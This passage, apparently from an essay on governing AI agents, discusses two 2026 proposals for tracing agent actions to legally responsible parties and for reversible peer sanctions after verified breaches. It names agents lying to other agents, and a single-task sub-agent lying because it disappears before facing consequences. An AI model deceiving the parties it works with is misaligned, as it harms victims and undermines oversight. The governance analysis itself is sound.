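A victim also gets nothing back when a liar loses its reputation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point and calls for a reliable way, with due process, to trace each agent's action to a legally responsible party. Victims could then seek compensation, and the reputation would belong to a party that can't disappear as easily as an agent can.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) combines the two approaches. An agent that observes a breach reports it, and once somebody has verified the breach, each counterparty restricts its dealings with the offender in proportion to the harm. The counterparties lift the restrictions after the offender makes amends, and the legal person behind the offender bears the effects. Even an agent with little authority could use this reversible form of the refusal sanction. For example, a sub-agent could decline a request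 from the agent directing it.

According to the same proposal, it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct, and the answer may differ between an agent that directs others, a peer from another organisation and a sub-agent created for a single task. The running example suggests that disapproval would not deter a single-task sub-agent from lying, because the sub-agent disappears before its next turn as listener and so has nothing to lose. Only its owner can have a reason to keep it honest.
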